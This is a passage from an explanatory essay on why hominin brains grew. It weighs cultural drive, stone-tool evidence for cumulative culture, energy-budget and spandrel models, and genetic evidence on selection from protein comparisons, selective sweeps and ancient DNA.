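| Group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
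| Social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69, or 0.36 after allowing for shared ancestry |
| Length of youth | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |

All three relationships have the same direction in real primates as in the simulated copiers, though the link with childhood length is much stronger in real primates. This match only weakly supports the hypothesis because other explanations predict some of the same relationships. Dunbar's account also links brain size to group size, and embodied capital theory links it to long childhoods.

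Street, Navarrete and colleagues (2017) tested the connection with culture more directly. According to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals*, they used databases covering 184 primate species and allowed for shared ancestry. Markov and Markov cite this work among the evidence that larger-brained primates learn more from one another, live longer and form larger groups. Cultural drive predicts this combination because long lives and large groups give animals more chances to learn. But a brain that evolved for finding fruit would also make an animal better at copying, so the correlation does not establish whether large brains or social learning came first.

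Under the cultural brain hypothesis, large brains can evolve even in solitary animals that learn on their own. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reports that the environment, not social life, explains brain size in octopuses, squid and their relatives. This finding fits the broad hypothesis, but it fits an ordinary ecological explanation equally well.

For cultural drive to work, better copiers must leave more offspring, and there is little direct evidence that they do. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* cites a study in which female baboons' foraging skill at one year old predicted their lifetime success. Baboons are weaned at about that age, so they seem to acquire the skills that matter before they have had most of their chances to learn from the wider group. But they might have copied their mothers, and baboons have no toolmaking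 tradition that takes years to learn.

### When culture became cumulative

Stone tools are the best record of how much hominins had to learn. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make tools of different ages. To find out how many steps hominins could have managed without cumulative culture, they looked at the tools of other primates, at the efforts of inexperienced people, and at stones that experimenters had flaked at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges:

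| Years ago | Steps in making a tool | Compared with tools made without cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1–6 | Within the range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4–7 | Overlaps the range and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 | 5–18 | Well above the range |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. Regular use of fire, hearths and tools with handles also appears after that date. If Paige and Perreault are right, cumulative culture could have contributed only to the later of Gingerich's two phases of brain growth.

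Many archaeologists put the beginning much earlier. Lewis and Laland describe the common view that *Homo erectus* already depended on accumulated knowledge, given its carefully shaped hand axes and its spread beyond Africa. Markov and Markov cite experiments suggesting that even the simplest early stone tools required accurate social learning. But *Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes stone flakes as a by-product that primates make whenever they pound with stones, so the oldest flakes may be weak evidence of a deliberate tradition.

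The comparison with inexperienced people probably makes the date too late. Living people's brains are about 60 percent larger than those of early *Homo erectus*, and the volunteers grew up surrounded by tools. An early *Homo erectus* may have needed help to learn a sequence that the volunteers could work out alone. Stone tools also preserve only part of what hominins knew, and a group could have built up knowledge of plants, animals or woodworking while its stone tools hardly changed.

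If culture started earlier, it could explain both phases of brain growth, but the pause between them would then be hard to explain, as it is for the theory of ecological dominance.

The skull evidence also limits how much cumulative culture can have strengthened selection on brain size. By the earlier estimates, average selection for larger brains was less than twice as strong between *Homo heidelbergensis* and Ice Age *Homo sapiens* as between *Australopithecus afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*. If culture made intelligence many times more valuable, most of the effect must have been on traits other than brain volume.

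### How culture could weaken selection

Copying can also replace thinking. In Muthukrishna's simulation, brains shrank while copiers were replacing individuals who learned alone, because copiers could use other people's discoveries without being able to make them. Brains grew again once most of the population copied. Muthukrishna and colleagues speculate that hominins turned to copying when forests gave way to savanna and large brains became harder to feed. They also suggest a similar process might explain the possible shrinkage of human brains since the Ice Age.

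A group can improve a technique that none of its members understands. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* mentions an experiment in which successive volunteers made a wheel turn faster without learning the physics behind it. The study's own simulated navigators improved their routes over generations without sophisticated communication or thought. If people can recognize and copy the best results, knowledge can accumulate without people becoming cleverer.

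Culture also makes skills easier to learn. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists simplified steps, rules of thumb and teaching among the changes that help people pass on a growing body of knowledge. Such changes reduce the advantage of being a good learner. If teaching raised everyone's success from 60 to 95 percent in the earlier example with two attempts per learner, a better copier's gain on each skill would fall from 0.74 to 0.10. The group would then need about seven times as many equally useful skills to keep selection for copying as strong as before.

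Division of labour has a similar effect. Suppose a group depends on 60 skills and everyone has to learn them all. Someone who can learn only 20 will lack two thirds of them. If the group divides into six trades and members exchange what they make, each person needs only ten skills, which the same person can easily learn. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect knowledge to keep growing in this way after difficult births and other limits have stopped brains from getting larger. However, specialisation could create new selection for intelligence if the best toolmakers or healers gained much more than average ones.

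Culture could therefore have strengthened selection for intelligence at one time and weakened it at another. While hominins had more useful skills to learn than most of them could master, better learners would have had a growing advantage. Once teaching and specialisation let nearly everyone learn the skills they needed, that advantage would have shrunk, even if the culture was advancing faster than ever.

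## Brain growth from lower costs or as a by-product

In most of the explanations so far, brains grew because intelligence became more useful to hominins. But brains could also have grown while intelligence stayed as useful as before, if larger brains became easier to feed. Net selection on brain size would then have varied even though the usefulness of intelligence did not. Brains could even have grown only because brain size was linked to another trait that selection favoured, in which case there may have been no selection for intelligence at all.

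### A level benefit and a halved cost

Suppose every extra 10 cubic centimetres of brain raises fitness by 1 percent through greater intelligence, however large the brain already is. The extra tissue also lowers fitness, and this loss grows with brain size, because each extra meal is harder to find than the last and a bigger head is harder to deliver. At 450 cubic centimetres the loss is also 1 percent, so brains have stopped growing. A richer diet then halves the loss at every size.

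| Brain volume (cm³) | Benefit of 10 cm³ more | Old cost | New cost | Net selection on the new diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 600 | 1% | 1.33% | 0.67% | +0.33% |
| 750 | 1% | 1.67% | 0.83% | +0.17% |
| 900 | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0 |

Brains double in size to 900 cubic centimetres and then stop growing. Net selection jumps from zero to 0.5 percent and then fades, although the benefit of intelligence never changes. Even if intelligence became a fifth less useful when the diet improved, brains would still grow to 720 cubic centimetres.

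If the benefit stayed the same, the cost would have to fall to a third of its old level for brains to triple in size. Tripling the benefit at the same cost would lead to the same final size, so we cannot tell from skulls which happened.

A sudden fall in the cost of large brains would appear in the fossil record as a jump in brain size, not as two million years of growth. With the variation assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 10 percent and a heritability of 0.5), brains would grow halfway to 900 cubic centimetres in about 620 generations, or roughly 16,000 years.

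If the cost instead took 3 million years to fall to a third, brains would grow about as fast as the cost fell. The benefit and the cost would almost cancel the whole time, leaving net selection at less than a hundredth of the benefit. So intelligence could have mattered a lot to survival while net selection on brain size stayed as weak as it appears from the skulls.

### What could have paid for a larger brain

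*The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for the expensive brain hypothesis, according to which every species would benefit from a larger brain but only some can supply the energy it needs. A species can do this by taking in more energy or by using less for something else, such as other organs, movement, growth or reproduction.

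The energy supply also has to be reliable, because even a short interruption can damage the brain. Body fat can meet only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's energy needs during starvation. Animals that regularly go hungry therefore tend to have small brains. In a comparison of 1,104 mammal species, hibernating species had smaller brains for their size than their non-hibernating relatives. Will and colleagues' finding that hominin brains were larger where rainfall was steadier fits this pattern.

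#### A smaller gut

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis, that a smaller gut freed the energy humans needed for a larger brain. According to *Brains and guts in human evolution*, brain tissue uses more than 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle. Yet mammals with relatively large brains do not have a relatively high resting metabolism, so Aiello and Wheeler looked for other organs that use less energy. Humans have a smaller gut than expected for a primate of their size, and the energy this saves roughly matches the extra energy the brain uses. A small gut requires food that is easy to digest, so on this view a better diet came first.

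Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After excluding fat from body size, they found that species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, but they did have less fat. Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, describes this as the typical trade-off in mammals. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that fat and brains are alternative protections against starvation, since an animal can live off its reserves or use its intelligence to find new food. Humans have both large brains and plenty of fat, perhaps because fat is less of a burden to carry when walking upright.

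Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports the objection that the hypothesis was only about human origins. That is a fair defence, because hominins could have evolved a trade-off that other mammals did not. But the evidence then comes largely from one species with a large brain and a small gut, which is not enough to show that a smaller gut freed energy for a larger brain. Aiello told Live Science that the explanation might combine a smaller gut with more body fat, the way humans walk and other factors.

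The trade-off is clearer in fish. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found that cichlids with larger brains had smaller guts, as well as larger eggs and longer parental care. According to Scientific American, breeding for large brains in the guppy selection experiment shrank the gut by a fifth in males and 8 percent in females. These fish also had 19 percent fewer offspring.

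The two sets of guppy lines differed by about 9 percent in brain size, so each extra percent of brain size went with a loss of about 2 percent in offspring. That is more than a thousand times the average net selection needed to triple hominin brain size. If larger brains reduced hominins' offspring on this scale, shrinking that loss by just 0.1 percent would have been enough to produce that selection. Fish in tanks are a rough guide to hominins, but the comparison shows why a small change in this loss could matter more than a large change in the demand for intelligence.

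#### More food and better food

Humans may have evolved larger brains without cutting energy use elsewhere in the body. Heldstab and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Herman Pontzer and colleagues, which found that humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes. In González-Forero's model, a kilogram of brain needs 313 megajoules a year to maintain, a figure taken from measurements. That is about 205 kilocalories a day. A human brain weighs about 0.9 kilograms more than a chimpanzee's, so the extra tissue needs roughly 185 kilocalories a day, less than a quarter of the 800. A higher energy intake could therefore have supplied the energy for the whole increase in brain size. But measurements of living people cannot show when that intake rose, or whether it rose before brains grew.

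Cooking makes food softer and easier to digest, so it could have increased the energy hominins got from each meal. But signs of regular fire use become common only from about 400,000 years ago, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles place the control of fire in the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago). Cooking could have contributed to the later of Gingerich's two phases of brain growth, but probably not to the earlier one, between 2 million and 1.5 million years ago, unless earlier fires left few traces. Meat is a better candidate for the earlier phase, since *Homo erectus* seems to have eaten more of it than australopithecines did.

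#### Help with children

Mothers can also raise larger-brained children if someone else helps to feed them. Heldstab and colleagues report that, among mammals, larger brains are associated with care from fathers but not with help from other group members. They think this is because fathers help more reliably, while older siblings and other helpers give less when food is short. Unreliable help can still leave mothers with more energy to have more babies.

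Studies across vertebrates also link brain size to how much parents invest in each offspring. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) found that large brains evolved together with prolonged feeding of the young. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) added two conditions, a warm body and large newborns. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* explains that brains work more efficiently when warm, and that a large brain is especially hard for a small young animal to supply with energy.

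Warm blood cannot explain why hominin brains grew when they did, because the ancestors of hominins had been warm-blooded for well over 100 million years. Longer feeding and more help from fathers could have begun at the right time, but neither leaves direct fossil evidence. Upright walking, which National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains* lists among the possible energy savings, came too early to be the trigger. *Australopithecus afarensis* already walked upright more than 3 million years ago, with a brain only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. The energy saved by walking upright may still have made later brain growth possible.

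#### When intelligence pays for itself

A brain's energy needs are not fully separate from its benefits, because hunting, cooking and sharing child care all depend partly on intelligence. Cleverer hominins could therefore have found the extra food that fed still larger brains. Heldstab and colleagues conclude that brains are most likely to grow when intelligence brings in energy, because that energy can support the extra tissue. A talent for making allies has to increase survival or reproduction a great deal to make up for the energy it uses, unless the allies also bring food.

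If hominins created their own energy supply in this way, intelligence made larger brains easier to feed, and this feedback meant that selection depended on how clever they already were. If energy became easier to get for outside reasons, such as a richer habitat, selection on brain size changed even though the benefits of intelligence stayed the same. The pace of brain growth would then mainly reflect how quickly the food supply improved, and would be a poor guide to how hard it was to improve intelligence.

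### Brains as a by-product of fertility

González-Forero's model has no direct selection on brains at all. It uses the energy budget from his 2018 model with Andy Gardner, but calculates evolution step by step instead of only the end point.

Genes in the model set how much effort goes into growing the brain, the reproductive tissue and the rest of the body at every tenth of a year up to the age of 47. Each of the resulting 1,410 genetic values can mutate separately. Every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and her fertility is proportional to her number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Nothing else affects fitness directly, so two females with the same number of follicles are equally fertile even if one is more intelligent.

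Brain size can therefore evolve only through its genetic link with follicles. In the equations for two related traits introduced earlier, the term for direct selection on the brain is zero, and the whole change comes from the covariance. González-Forero's version adds up this effect over all ages:

change in brain size at age *a* = *m* × the sum, over every age *j*, of *C*(*a*, *j*) × β(*j*)

Here *m* measures the supply of new mutations, *C*(*a*, *j*) is the genetic covariance between brain size at age *a* and follicles at age *j*, and β(*j*) is the strength of selection on follicles at age *j*. If every covariance were zero, brain size would never change.

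#### Where the link comes from

Brain size and follicle number are linked through female development. A mutation that puts more energy into a female's brain during childhood leaves less for follicles at first. With a larger brain, she then learns more skills and uses them to obtain more energy, so as an adult she can support more follicles than she would have otherwise. The genetic covariance between brain size and follicle number is therefore negative early in life and positive later.

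Suppose such a mutation removes 2 units of follicles at age 12 and adds 3 at age 30. Selection is weaker at later ages because fewer females live to reach them, so a unit counts for 1 at age 12 and 0.8 at age 30. The total effect on fitness is −2 + 2.4 = +0.4, so the mutation spreads. If skill brought in less food, so that the gain at age 30 was only 2 units, the total would be −2 + 1.6 = −0.4 and brains would shrink, even though selection on follicles would be the same.

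Ecology and culture matter in the model because they change this later gain. The gain is larger when females find food alone than when they can rely on a partner's skill. It is also larger when the returns on learning diminish slowly, as they might if culture kept supplying adults with more to learn. The model does not simulate culture itself.

The outcome also depends on the body size of ancestral females. If they are small, the link becomes negative and the brain disappears under the conditions that otherwise produce *Homo sapiens*. Small-bodied ancestors can still evolve large brains if they face only ecological challenges.

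#### Seven hominins from one model

González-Forero began with females about the size of australopithecines. He then reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species by changing only the mix of challenges, the returns on learning and how partners' skills combine. The match is less accurate for *Australopithecus afarensis* than for the six species of *Homo*.

In the model run that leads to *Homo sapiens*, switching to the new conditions immediately enlarges brains to about 0.6 kilograms, because the same genes now produce different growth. Evolution then raises brain size to 1.3 kilograms and body mass from about 30 to 50 kilograms. Females start reproducing later but become more fertile as adults. Skill, measured in terabytes of memory, doubles from about 2 to 4.

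The way bodies develop could not produce this growth without selection. González-Forero generated a million random sets of genes under the same conditions, and only about 4 percent produced bodies that were not made entirely of brain. None of these had a brain and body of hominin size. Selection for follicles was needed for larger brains to evolve, and development determined the outcome of that selection.

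#### The spandrel defence

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the human brain in this model as a spandrel, a term that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture. A spandrel is the space between an arch and the structure around it. It can be useful, but building an arch creates it automatically. In the model, the brain is similarly a by-product of follicles, even though females need their brains to find food.

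Barbara Finlay and colleagues had earlier suggested, for different reasons, that the human brain was a spandrel. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, most commentators dismissed the idea because they found it hard to believe that such a complex, energy-intensive and useful organ could be a by-product. The model shows, however, that this is possible under some conditions.

But the model rules out direct selection on brains by assumption. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this follows necessarily from making survival constant and fertility dependent only on follicles, and they say future versions could let intelligence improve survival. If cleverer hominins were better at escaping leopards, for example, there would be direct selection for intelligence. The more informative result is that brains can reach human size without such selection.

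The match with real species is also weaker evidence than it appears, because González-Forero and Gardner chose the mixture of challenges for each species by searching for the one that best reproduced its adult brain and body sizes. The evolutionary paths to those sizes are a better test, and several fit badly. If each simulated step is assumed, for illustration, to last 11,500 years, *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *Homo habilis*-like start, much earlier than in the fossil record. The brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling at the right size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles attribute this to sudden changes in conditions in the model, which would probably have been gradual in nature.

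They also cite genetic evidence for a link between brains and fertility. For example, genes associated with skull shape are more active in the female reproductive system, and many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testes. This only weakly supports the model, because the model links brains and fertility through energy, and no mutation in it directly affects the growth of two tissues. A better test would be whether people or animals with larger brains gain enough food to become more fertile later in life. The guppies showed the opposite relationship, but they lived in tanks where being clever brought little extra food.

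### What counts as selection for intelligence

Whether the brain is a by-product depends on which effects count as selection. Direct selection on a trait excludes the trait's effects through other measured traits. Total selection includes them, such as when a larger brain leads to more skill, more food and more follicles. Most biologists who say that selection favoured intelligence because it helped hominins find food mean something close to total selection, which the model includes.

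Direct selection on skill stays at zero throughout the run, even though skill doubles. Total selection on skill, by contrast, starts positive and weakens as brains get larger, but never reaches zero. Total selection on brain size also starts positive, but becomes slightly negative by the time brains reach human size. Slightly smaller brains would then increase fitness, but the genes control growth effort at each age, and no small change in that effort would increase fitness.

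Neither measure supports the premise that selection for intelligence was constant in strength. In the model, the pace of progress also does not depend only on the strength of selection. When brains stop growing, selection still favours more follicles, but almost no heritable variation remains that would increase their number. In Lande's equation, β is still positive, but the response has stopped because the useful part of *V* has run out.

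## What genomes show about changes in selection

Skulls show little more than the size and outer shape of brains. DNA can also preserve traces of selection on brain wiring, learning or temperament, because a gene variant that spreads faster than it would by chance leaves a pattern in later genomes. Four kinds of genetic evidence are relevant to how selection changed during human evolution, and they cover very different periods.

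| Evidence | Period it covers | What geneticists look for |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins compared between species | Millions of years | More changes to a protein than expected |
| Fast-changing regions | Millions of years | DNA that hardly changed in other animals but changed quickly in humans |
| Sweeps in living people | Roughly the last 200,000 years | Long identical stretches of DNA around a common variant |
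| Ancient DNA | Mostly the last 10,000 years | Variants that steadily became more or less common |

Most brain growth happened between about 3 million and 200,000 years ago. Selective sweeps and ancient DNA are too recent to cover that period. Comparisons between species cover it, but they show only the total genetic change since two lineages separated, without dating individual changes.

### Proteins in humans and chimpanzees

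Many genes are instructions for building proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Some mutations in these genes replace one amino acid with another. Others are silent, because the new code stands for the same amino acid. Silent changes build up at roughly the rate of mutation, so geneticists use them as a baseline. The ratio ω is the number of amino acid changes divided by the number of silent ones, then divided by about 2.45, because genes have about 2.45 times as many places where a mutation alters the protein as places where it is silent. If a gene has 10 amino acid changes and 20 silent ones, ω is (10/20)/2.45, or about 0.2. Selection has then probably removed about four fifths of the mutations that altered the protein. A value above 1 suggests that selection favoured altered versions.

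In 2004 Steve Dorus and colleagues reported that genes of the nervous system had evolved faster in primates than in rodents, and faster in humans than in chimpanzees, which they attributed to selection for better proteins. Peng Shi, Margaret Bakewell and Jianzhi Zhang tested the claim in a 2006 study, which is also a chapter of Bakewell's *Genomic Patterns of Gene Evolution* (2011). They compared 13,955 genes in humans and chimpanzees, using the macaque to tell which of the two had changed. The chimpanzee genome was still a rough draft, and its sequencing errors looked like chimpanzee mutations, so they added 7,315 random errors to the human sequences to make the comparison fair.

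For the 249 genes most specific to the brain, ω was 0.205 in humans and 0.198 in chimpanzees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Genes chosen by four other definitions of a brain gene also showed no sign of faster evolution in humans, even though most of these definitions picked out different genes. Dorus and colleagues had compared only 24 genes between humans and chimpanzees, all of which were already known to have evolved faster in the human lineage than in the macaque lineage. When Shi and colleagues used 146 genes from Dorus's full list, the difference between humans and chimpanzees disappeared.

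Across all the genes, ω was 11 percent higher in humans than in chimpanzees. Human ancestors probably had a smaller breeding population, in which chance more often spreads slightly harmful mutations that selection would remove from a larger one. The higher ω is therefore not a sign of stronger selection. The difference was smaller for brain genes than for other genes, in some analyses significantly smaller. Wang, Chien and colleagues (2006) similarly reported in *Rate of Evolution in Brain-Expressed Genes in Humans and Other Primates* that, relative to the genome as a whole, proteins active in the brain probably evolved more slowly in humans than in chimpanzees, or at most equally fast.

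Humans don't have an unusually large number of genes favoured by selection either. In 2007 Bakewell, Shi and Zhang found signs of positive selection (selection for a new variant) in 233 chimpanzee genes and 154 human ones. *The role of positive selection in determining the molecular cause* reports that 21 and 2 of these remained after a strict correction for the number of genes tested, and its own analysis found 162 and 54. A later comparison, *Comparable Number of Genes Having Experienced Positive Selection among Great Ape Species*, found similar numbers in all the great apes, so the chimpanzee lead may depend on the method. If the lead is real, population size could again explain it, because a small population loses more of its slightly useful mutations by chance. Two lineages under equally strong selection can therefore have different numbers of favoured genes.

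Dumas, Malesys and Bourgeron (2021), in *Systematic detection of brain protein-coding genes under positive selection during primate evolution*, measured how far 11,667 human proteins had changed since the common ancestor of the primates they compared. Brain proteins were among the most strongly conserved. Of the 427 most constrained genes, 70 percent had some connection with the brain, compared with 39 percent of the 352 genes with the strongest signs of positive selection.

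The exceptions include several genes whose mutations cause microcephaly, a condition in which the brain is abnormally small. Dumas and colleagues suggest that these genes helped to enlarge the human brain. But the changes in them may be much older than that enlargement. In *Accelerated Evolution of the ASPM Gene Controlling Brain Size* (2004), Kouprina, Pavlicek and colleagues report that this microcephaly gene began evolving faster before the human brain expanded.

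### Changes outside proteins

A protein often does several jobs in different parts of the body, so a mutation that improves its work in the brain may damage its work elsewhere. Mutations in regulatory DNA, which controls when and where a gene is active, can avoid this problem. For example, one such mutation might keep the cells that produce neurons dividing for longer before birth without changing the same gene's activity in the liver. Strong selection for larger or better brains could therefore have changed many regulatory sequences but few proteins. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that gene activity in the human brain evolved faster even as the evolution of its proteins slowed.

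There is some direct evidence of selection on regulatory DNA, which switches genes on and off. *Evolutionary Processes Acting on Candidate cis-Regulatory Regions in Humans* found signs of positive selection in regulatory DNA near genes active in the fetal brain, but no excess of it in the protein-coding parts of such genes. The evidence from adult brains is less consistent. Some studies found that human and chimpanzee gene activity differs especially in the brain, while another found larger differences in the heart, kidney, liver and testis than in the brain.

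Protein comparisons also miss new genes. Dumas and colleagues included only genes with a single matching copy in each species, which excluded *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NLA*. These two genes arose when older genes were duplicated in the lineage of *Homo*, and both increase neuron production when researchers activate them in mouse brains. A handful of such genes could have greatly affected brain size without changing the average ω of brain genes.

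The most striking regulatory candidates are human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that barely changed throughout vertebrate evolution and then changed quickly in humans. HAR1, the fastest-changing, is part of a gene that makes RNA instead of protein. Bownds (2006), in *An RNA gene expressed during cortical development evolved rapidly in humans*, quotes the discoverers of HAR1, who found that the gene is active in certain neurons of the developing neocortex.

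These fast-changing regions are not by themselves proof of selection, because biased gene conversion may also have produced them. When paired chromosomes exchange DNA, the cell's repair machinery slightly favours some genetic letters over others, which can spread useless or even harmful mutations.

Fossil DNA gives a rough idea of when the regions changed. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* compared them with the genomes of Neanderthals and Denisovans, a related group from Asia. It found that 8 percent of the changes were missing from both and therefore recent. If our lineage separated from theirs about 600,000 years ago, that period is about a tenth of the time since the split from chimpanzees, so the accelerated regions as a group did not obviously change faster towards the end. The changes within them tended to cluster in time, which suggests bursts.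 But nobody knows how many of the bursts affected the brain, and the other 92 percent of the changes could have happened at any point in the more than 5 million years before the separation.

### More people, more mutations

When selection favours a new mutation, the DNA around it spreads too. Geneticists call this a sweep. Over the generations, chromosomes exchange segments, which shortens the stretch of DNA that carriers of the mutation share. A variant that is common but still sits in a long shared stretch has therefore probably spread quickly, and the length of the stretch can be used to estimate the variant's age.

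In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007) found between 2,300 and just over 3,000 selective sweeps in each of three groups of living people, with ancestry from West Africa, northern Europe and East Asia. Most of the sweeps were younger than 40,000 years. In *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks argues that adaptation could not always have been this fast. He puts the recent pace at about one favoured mutation every two years. Humans and chimpanzees have had about 12 million years of separate evolution between them, so at that pace they should differ by some 6 million favoured mutations. They differ by only about 40,000 amino acids, and selection may have favoured only a third of those. Constant sweeps at the recent rate would also have left people with less than a tenth of their actual genetic diversity. Hawks concludes that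 adaptive evolution has recently sped up about a hundredfold.

The main cause he proposes is population growth. Every child is born with new mutations, so a population a hundred times larger produces a hundred times as many. Most useful mutations still disappear by chance while they are rare. One that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading, so nine out of ten mutations with a 5 percent advantage are lost. If *N* is the size of the population and *u* is the chance that a newborn's copy of the genome carries a new mutation of this kind, the number of sweeps that start in each generation is:

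2*N* × *u* × 2*s* = 4*Nus*

Suppose *u* is one in a million and *s* is 0.01. A population of 10,000 starts one successful sweep every 2,500 generations, and a population of 1 million starts one every 25. Evolution is a hundred times faster in the larger population, but each mutation has the same advantage. In Lande's equation, the extra mutations increase the heritable variation, *V*, but don't change the selection gradient, β.

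Hawks's explanation depends on changed conditions as well as population size. A population that has lived in the same conditions for a long time is probably close to its optimum, so few new mutations would help it, however large it is. He argues that farming, town life and new diseases changed the optimum, and that large populations then adapted quickly. In this account, selection changed mainly on traits such as disease resistance, digestion and skin colour. The hundredfold figure, which Yudkowsky also uses, therefore does not estimate how much selection for intelligence increased.

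The ages of the sweeps fit the idea that population growth mattered. The African sample contains more old sweeps than the European one, which is expected if Africa had more people during the Ice Age. The European sweeps peak later. Hawks adds, in an exchange on Popgen Ramblings (2007), that small hominin groups often died out and others took over their land. Until larger and more settled groups appeared, this may have made the population evolve as if it were less than a tenth of its actual size.

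#### Was the acceleration real?

A blogger quoted by Econlib (2007) pointed out that a test that detects recent sweeps better than old ones will make adaptation seem to accelerate even if its pace never changed. Hawks agreed that the method missed many sweeps older than 20,000 years. But he gave a good answer to this objection in Popgen Ramblings' *why simulations are important* (2007), arguing that adding the missed sweeps would strengthen his case. If the rate of adaptation had been constant, more sweeps would mean a higher rate, which is harder to reconcile with how diverse people still are.

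The size of the estimated acceleration depends on how many of the detected sweeps are false. If 95 percent were false, the hundredfold increase would shrink to fivefold, and if 99 percent were false, it would vanish. Popgen Ramblings' *RE why-simulations-are-important* (2007) objected that nobody had properly measured the method's error rate. One check shuffled the genetic markers along a chromosome, but this destroys the links between neighbouring markers that can produce false sweeps. The blogger was inclined to believe that human evolution had changed pace but did not think the study had shown it, and suggested simulating a constant flow of favoured mutations to see what the test would detect.

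In a later essay, *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks accepts that his group knew too little about past migrations and mixing, which may have inflated the estimate. The method also missed selection on variants that were already common, which would have lowered the estimate. McCoy and Akey (2017), in *Selection plays the hand it was dealt*, describe evidence that recent human adaptation often worked on such existing variants. Cognition depends on thousands of them, and a population with plenty of heritable variation can respond to selection at once, without waiting for a new mutation.

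### Ancient DNA from West Eurasia

Geneticists can use genomes from skeletons to track how variants became more or less common over time. The largest such study so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by the geneticist David Reich. It covers 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, 10,016 of them with new data, along with 6,438 people from recent times.

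Migration is the main difficulty in detecting selection. Farmers from the Near East and herders from the steppe moved into Europe, and a variant could have become common there simply because the newcomers carried it. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how closely every individual was related to every other, then tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common a variant was among them, beyond what their ancestry predicted.

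Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where the probability of directional selection was above 99 percent. Earlier studies of this kind found 12 in 2015 and 21 in 2024. Outside a cluster of immune genes, the median advantage or disadvantage of a variant was 0.86 percent per generation. From weaker signals, they estimate that selection acted on at least 3,800 places. Even so, directional selection accounts for only about 2 percent of changes in the frequency of variants. Migration, chance and selection that kept changing direction produced the rest.

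Selection this widespread cannot have gone on unchanged for long. If it had lasted for tens of thousands of years, there would now be many variants that everyone in one population carries and nobody in another does. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence that very few such variants exist, including *The Role of Geography in Human Adaptation* (Coop, Pickrell and colleagues, 2009). So either selection became much stronger after farming began, or strong selection was always common but kept changing direction. Hawks favours the first explanation and sees Akbari and colleagues' study as confirming his own work. Akbari and colleagues call changing selection the simplest explanation, though they think the new way of life contributed.

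Selection on some variants clearly changed direction. A variant of the gene *TYK2* that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3 percent. Around a third of the favoured variants arose as new mutations about ten times as long ago as they would have if their present advantage had been constant.

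Selection on traits connected with immunity, the heart and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before. *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Reich, lists intelligence among the traits whose genes were changing most at that time. The published comparison gives little support for this, since it shows no increase in selection on mental and psychiatric traits and only a borderline increase for behavioural traits.

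#### Variants linked to test scores and schooling

Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores to look for selection spread thinly over many variants. A polygenic score adds up thousands of variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in living people. Over 10,000 years, the average score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations, for years of schooling by 0.63 and for household income by 1.12. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, with almost no rise since. In Iceland, selection has lowered the schooling score over the past century. Taken at face value, these results show that selection on these variants was not constant even within the last 10,000 years.

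To compare this result with the fossil estimates, suppose the test score predictor captures a tenth of the variation in test results, a correlation of about 0.32. The predictor's rise of 0.74 standard deviations in 400 generations then requires a selection differential on the tested ability of about 0.006 standard deviations per generation. This is more than 30 times the average selection on brain size during the period when brains tripled in size. It does not show that selection had strengthened, though, because Gingerich's rule predicts an even larger difference from the shorter time span alone.

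#### Population structure

A polygenic score can be wrong if it includes variants that are correlated with a trait only because of ancestry. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* illustrates this using a simulated trait that genes do not affect. If two populations differ in the trait because of their environments, variants that happen to be more common in one of them will seem to influence it. The resulting score shows a large genetic difference that doesn't exist. In ancient DNA, a change in the mix of ancestries over time could look like selection for the same reason.

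Akbari and colleagues found an overwhelming trend in the height score, but it disappeared when they corrected for ancestry. The rise in the schooling score survived the correction. It also appeared when they used variants' effects estimated in East Asians. This is a strong check because East Asian population structure is unrelated to that of West Eurasia, so the same errors should not appear in both. When they used effects measured within families, whose members share the same ancestry, the trend was in the same direction but statistically much weaker. Chance alone would produce such a trend 2 to 3 percent of the time. Population structure therefore probably does not explain the whole rise, though it could have exaggerated its size.

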